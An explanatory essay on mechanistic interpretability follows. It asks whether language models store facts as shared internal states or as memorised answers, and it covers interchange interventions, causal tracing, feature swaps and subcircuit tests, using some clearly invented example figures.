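*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether revision solves the problem, because someone might invent supply lines that spread revisions as well as damage. For example, a device could copy any change about John to every cell in his row. But this grid would behave much like one with a single entry for John, and one change would correctly update all ten sentences. If we care about how widely a system can use a fact, it's unclear whether we should still call this separate storage.

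### Budding's argument that language models have tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have *tacit knowledge* in Davies's sense. Tacit knowledge lies between two other kinds. A database with a row for France's capital has explicit knowledge, which a programmer could read off. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match it. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, whichever it actually uses. Davies attributes a rule to a system only if a matching causal structure inside the system produces the behaviour. He sets three conditions:

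- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs mean something, as sentences do.
- *Causal systematicity.* Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal factor helps to produce all of those outputs.
- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs share an internal property that leads the system to process them with that factor.

In Budding's example, a small network completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If it is causally systematic, every sentence about the Eiffel Tower goes through one internal factor and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate goes through another, so altering the first factor changes all the answers about the tower. A network that has memorised its training sentences has a separate path for each one, so altering one path changes only one answer.

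The factor also has to be specific to its subject. The program that searches a table of strings helps produce every reply, so breaking it would spoil replies about Berlin as well as Paris. The program is therefore a common cause of the replies, but it doesn't represent any fact.

Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the third condition. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical property that could trigger the same process. Budding replies that similar activations are enough. Language models produce similar activations for inputs with similar meanings, and this can lead to similar processing.

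Closeness alone seems too weak a condition. "The capital of France" and "the capital of Italy" are also close in meaning, and a model has to answer them differently. Closeness may help explain how a model could treat related inputs alike, but showing that it does so requires an intervention.

As evidence, Budding cites *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower. Most of its answers to reworded questions also changed, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. This is evidence that a model's answers to several wordings of one question have a common cause. It is weaker evidence that answers to different questions about the same fact do. The edits that Hase and colleagues made in their Wikidata world mostly failed to carry over to questions of that kind. Budding calls the evidence preliminary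 and notes that it comes from an early model.

Evans didn't regard tacit knowledge of word meanings as a belief. A rat that was once made sick by a food can only avoid it, whereas a person who believes the food is poisonous can also warn her family or take small doses to build up resistance. Evans thought that knowledge of how words contribute to sentences resembles the rat's state, because speakers use it only for speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and concludes that this tacit knowledge isn't knowledge at all. A model's state for France's capital would be less restricted if it also helped the model answer questions about parliaments, embassies and travel. A tester therefore needs to vary the kind of question as well as the wording.

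### Copying a state from one run into another

An *interchange intervention* replaces an internal state with one that the model produced for another prompt. To test whether one state for the capital also serves questions about the parliament, a tester could take these steps:

1. Run the model on "The French parliament meets in the city of" and check that it answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is" and record the activations that are supposed to represent the capital.
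3. Run the first prompt again, replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and let the model compute everything that follows.
4. Compare the new answer with the predicted one, "Rome".

The two prompts need to be about different things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the simpler example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", those activations contain information that differs between the prompts. They note that the test can't detect information common to both prompts, such as that the answer is a city. It also can't show that the model uses the same state to answer other questions, because the prompts differ only in the country named.

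The tester also has to say what the copied state represents, because different states lead to different predictions:

| First prompt | Original answer | After copying a state for "Italy" as the country | After copying a state for "Rome" as the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| The French parliament meets in the city of | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| The main language of France is | French | Italian | French |

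The question about language tests whether copying the activations gave the model a new fact about France or only the answer to the other prompt. Activations near the end of a run largely determine the next word, so copying them would make the model answer "Rome" to almost anything. If the model says the main language of France is Rome, only the answer was transferred.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*:

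accuracy = pairs of prompts where the new answer matches the prediction ÷ all pairs tested

Suppose a tester copies the state for the capital in 200 pairs. The answer should change in 150 of them and stay the same in the other 50, which are about languages. Here are invented results for three states:

| Copied state | Correct changes, out of 150 | Correctly unchanged, out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
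| One the model ignores | 0 | 50 | 25% |
| One that contains only the next word | 150 | 0 | 75% |
| One that represents the capital | 120 | 45 | 82.5% |

The last two overall scores are close, although the states do very different things. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately shows the difference. The tester should also leave out pairs where the model answered either original prompt wrongly, because changing the state could not then be expected to give the predicted result.

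Finding the right activations to copy is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Copying one neuron may therefore change too little about the capital and too much about other subjects. Sharkey and colleagues describe *distributed alignment search*, which uses the results of interventions to learn which combination of activations represents a concept. A flexible search might find a combination that controls the answers only in the pairs used for the search. Testing the combination on new countries and new questions would reduce that risk, as testing a probe on new topics does.

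### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in which replacing Texas with California changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They broke the model's activations into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, and drew a graph of how these affected one another. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" showed a feature for Texas and another for saying a capital, which together led to "Austin".

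Replacing the Texas feature with California was more informative than just removing it. If removing the feature had stopped the model from naming Austin, we would have known only that the feature mattered somehow. The answer "Sacramento" indicates that later steps use the feature to determine which state's capital to give. A model that had only memorised "Austin" as a reply to "Dallas" would have no intermediate step where California could replace Texas.

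The same method worked on a relation between words. When the researchers replaced the feature for "antonym" with one for "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, as we might expect if the training text often mentions the two cities together. The model's answer can therefore depend partly on the intermediate state and partly on a direct association.

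An example with invented figures shows why this makes representation a matter of degree. A model gives every possible next word a score, and each extra point multiplies that word's odds by about 2.7. The example assumes that Austin and Sacramento are the only candidates, that the scores from the two routes add together, and that California adds as much to Sacramento's score as Texas does to Austin's.

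| | Points for Austin through Texas | Points for Austin directly | Original answer | Answer after replacing Texas with California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | Austin, 98% | Sacramento, 88% |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | Austin, 99% | Austin, 73% |

Model A gets a quarter of its score for Austin from the shortcut, and Model B gets two-fifths of its score for Austin through Texas. A tester who looks only at the final answer would miss both contributions, passing Model A and failing Model B. To estimate these shares, the tester needs to record how far the probabilities move as well as which answer ranks first.

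The balance can also differ between questions in the same model. People presumably write "Austin" near "Dallas" far more often than near the name of a small Texas town, so the shortcut may be weaker for the small town. A tester could try many towns in each state and report results separately for well-known and obscure ones.

Anthropic also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. A single state could therefore help the model answer questions in both English and French. But this result is about features in general, and doesn't show that the model uses one particular state for France's capital to answer every question about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also dates from 2024, so current models may use a different mix of routes to an answer.

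### A network that memorised and then calculated

An earlier experiment separated memorising from calculating more clearly, in a network far simpler than a language model. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition. Sharkey and colleagues note that it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which describe patterns as combinations of waves.

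The method is easiest to picture on a clock. The number 8 sits at 240° and the number 7 at 210°. Adding the angles gives 450°, which is one full turn and 90° more, and 90° is 3 o'clock. For addition that wraps around at n, the network can score each possible answer c to the sum of a and b with

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ n)

Here k is the frequency of the wave. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, nearby wrong answers may score almost as high. When n = 113 and k = 1, for example, an answer that is wrong by 1 still scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the others.

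Once the researchers knew which frequencies the network used, they removed those waves and tested it on sums from its training data, which it could then answer correctly only from memory. They also kept only those waves, to test the general method without the memorised answers. They repeated both tests during training and found that the general method was developing while the network still did poorly on new sums. Memorising and calculating therefore overlapped in the same weights, and accuracy on new sums was a late sign of the change from one to the other.

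These measurements relied on an exact formula for the general method, and there isn't one for capitals. Researchers can still look for a shared state and for direct routes alongside it, as in the Dallas case, but they don't know in advance what either should look like.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues tried to locate facts with a method called *causal tracing*, which works by damaging a run and then repairing it. In outline:

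1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and record its activations.
2. Run it again, but corrupt the activations so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Repeat the corrupted run, each time restoring the original activations at one place.
4. Note which restorations bring back the answer.

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 in the normal run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.56 after one restoration, the restoration recovered (0.56 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 60%, of the lost probability.

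The method pointed to components called MLP modules in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these modules work like pairs of keys and values. When the model processes "Space Needle", the name acts as a key, and the modules add the tower's location and other properties to the activations.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that edits elsewhere in a model could work about as well as edits at the place where tracing locates a fact. Budding's interpretation is that tracing may find only some of the components involved, because several layers can do similar work. Information about the tower may also pass through many layers, so that an editor can change it before or after the place where the tracing effect is strongest. These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but they still give a good reason not to treat a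 traced location as the only place where the fact is stored.

Tracing also needs a way to distinguish recall from guessing. Suppose a model says that a little-known person named Giulia Romano was born in Italy. It may have stored her birthplace or guessed it from her name. Restoring the activations for her name would bring back the answer "Italy" even if they only marked the name as Italian.

Researchers can distinguish recalled answers from guesses by asking about invented people with similar names. If the model gives "Italy" just as confidently for them, its answer about the real person is probably a guess. Similarly, a model that guesses capitals by naming the largest city will answer "Sydney" for Australia. Researchers should then trace recalled and guessed answers separately, since an average over both might not accurately describe either kind.

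### Testing a subcircuit and everything outside it

Researchers can also intervene on a *subcircuit*, a set of connected components that they think produces an answer. To test its *counterfactual faithfulness*, they swap either the subcircuit or the rest of the model between two runs. With prompts about the capitals of France and Italy, there are four tests of whether a subcircuit is responsible for the answer "Paris":

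| Property | Run the model on | Copy in from the other run | Result if the subcircuit has the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Italy | The subcircuit | The answer becomes "Paris" |
| Necessity | France | The subcircuit | The answer is no longer "Paris" |
| Completeness | Italy | Everything outside the subcircuit | The answer does not become "Paris" |
| Independence | France | Everything outside the subcircuit | The answer stays "Paris" |

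The tests of necessity and completeness both combine a subcircuit from the Italy run with surroundings from the France run, but they differ in which part is copied and held fixed while the model recomputes the other. The necessity test copies the subcircuit, so the surroundings can change in response, while the completeness test copies the surroundings, so the subcircuit can change. The tests of sufficiency and independence differ in the same way.

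The completeness test is particularly useful for finding shortcuts. In the invented Model B, the direct route from Dallas gives Austin 3 points, while a state representing California would give Sacramento only 2. Copying the direct route into a run about a Californian city would therefore be enough to produce "Austin". A subcircuit with only the route through Texas misses this shortcut, so it would fail the test.

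In one toy network, several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity, but only one had the highest scores on both completeness and independence. That narrowed down which components mattered but didn't settle how they were connected, because several versions of the best subcircuit with the same components but different connections scored the same.

### How interventions can mislead

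An intervention can put a model into a state that it never produces by itself, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that this can cause unusual behaviour. Random noise can create such a state, but so can copied activations that don't normally occur with the model's other activations. In the Dallas experiment, for example, the model processed the word "Dallas" along with an internal state for California. A wrong answer after such a change may mean only that the change disrupted the model's processing.

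As a control, the tester can copy the same activations from a differently worded prompt about France, such as "Which city is France's capital?" If the model still says that the French parliament meets in Paris, the copying itself probably does little damage. If the answer changes, the tester can't interpret the results of copying from a prompt about Italy.

Changing a component that the model uses may have no effect on the answer, because other components can compensate. Suppose "Paris" needs 2 points to be the model's answer, and two components each supply 3. Removing either one leaves 3 points, so the answer stays the same, and a tester who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The tester has to remove both to see that the model depends on them. In some networks, later components also contribute more than usual when earlier ones are damaged.

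Testing combinations of components quickly becomes compute-intensive. A model with 1,000 candidate components has 499,500 pairs, and each pair needs its own run. Sharkey and colleagues note that even testing every component once can take too much compute in a large model. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each intervention, but a gradient describes a small change and can miss the effect of removing a component entirely.

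A successful intervention may still support several explanations. Sharkey and colleagues cite cases where different methods gave different accounts of the same behaviour, and others where convincing interpretations turned out to be false. They criticise the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions. A tester can reduce this risk by writing down the predicted answers before the intervention and including questions for which competing explanations imply different results. For example, if the competing explanations are that a state represents France and that it represents Paris, the question about France's main language can distinguish between them.

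Researchers can also try a method on networks they have built by hand and understand. To test whether it detects memorised answers, they could build one network with a separate entry for each question about France and another with a single shared entry for its capital. They could give both networks to a tester who doesn't know which is which. If the tester can't tell them apart using the method, the method is unlikely to distinguish the two cases in a large language model.
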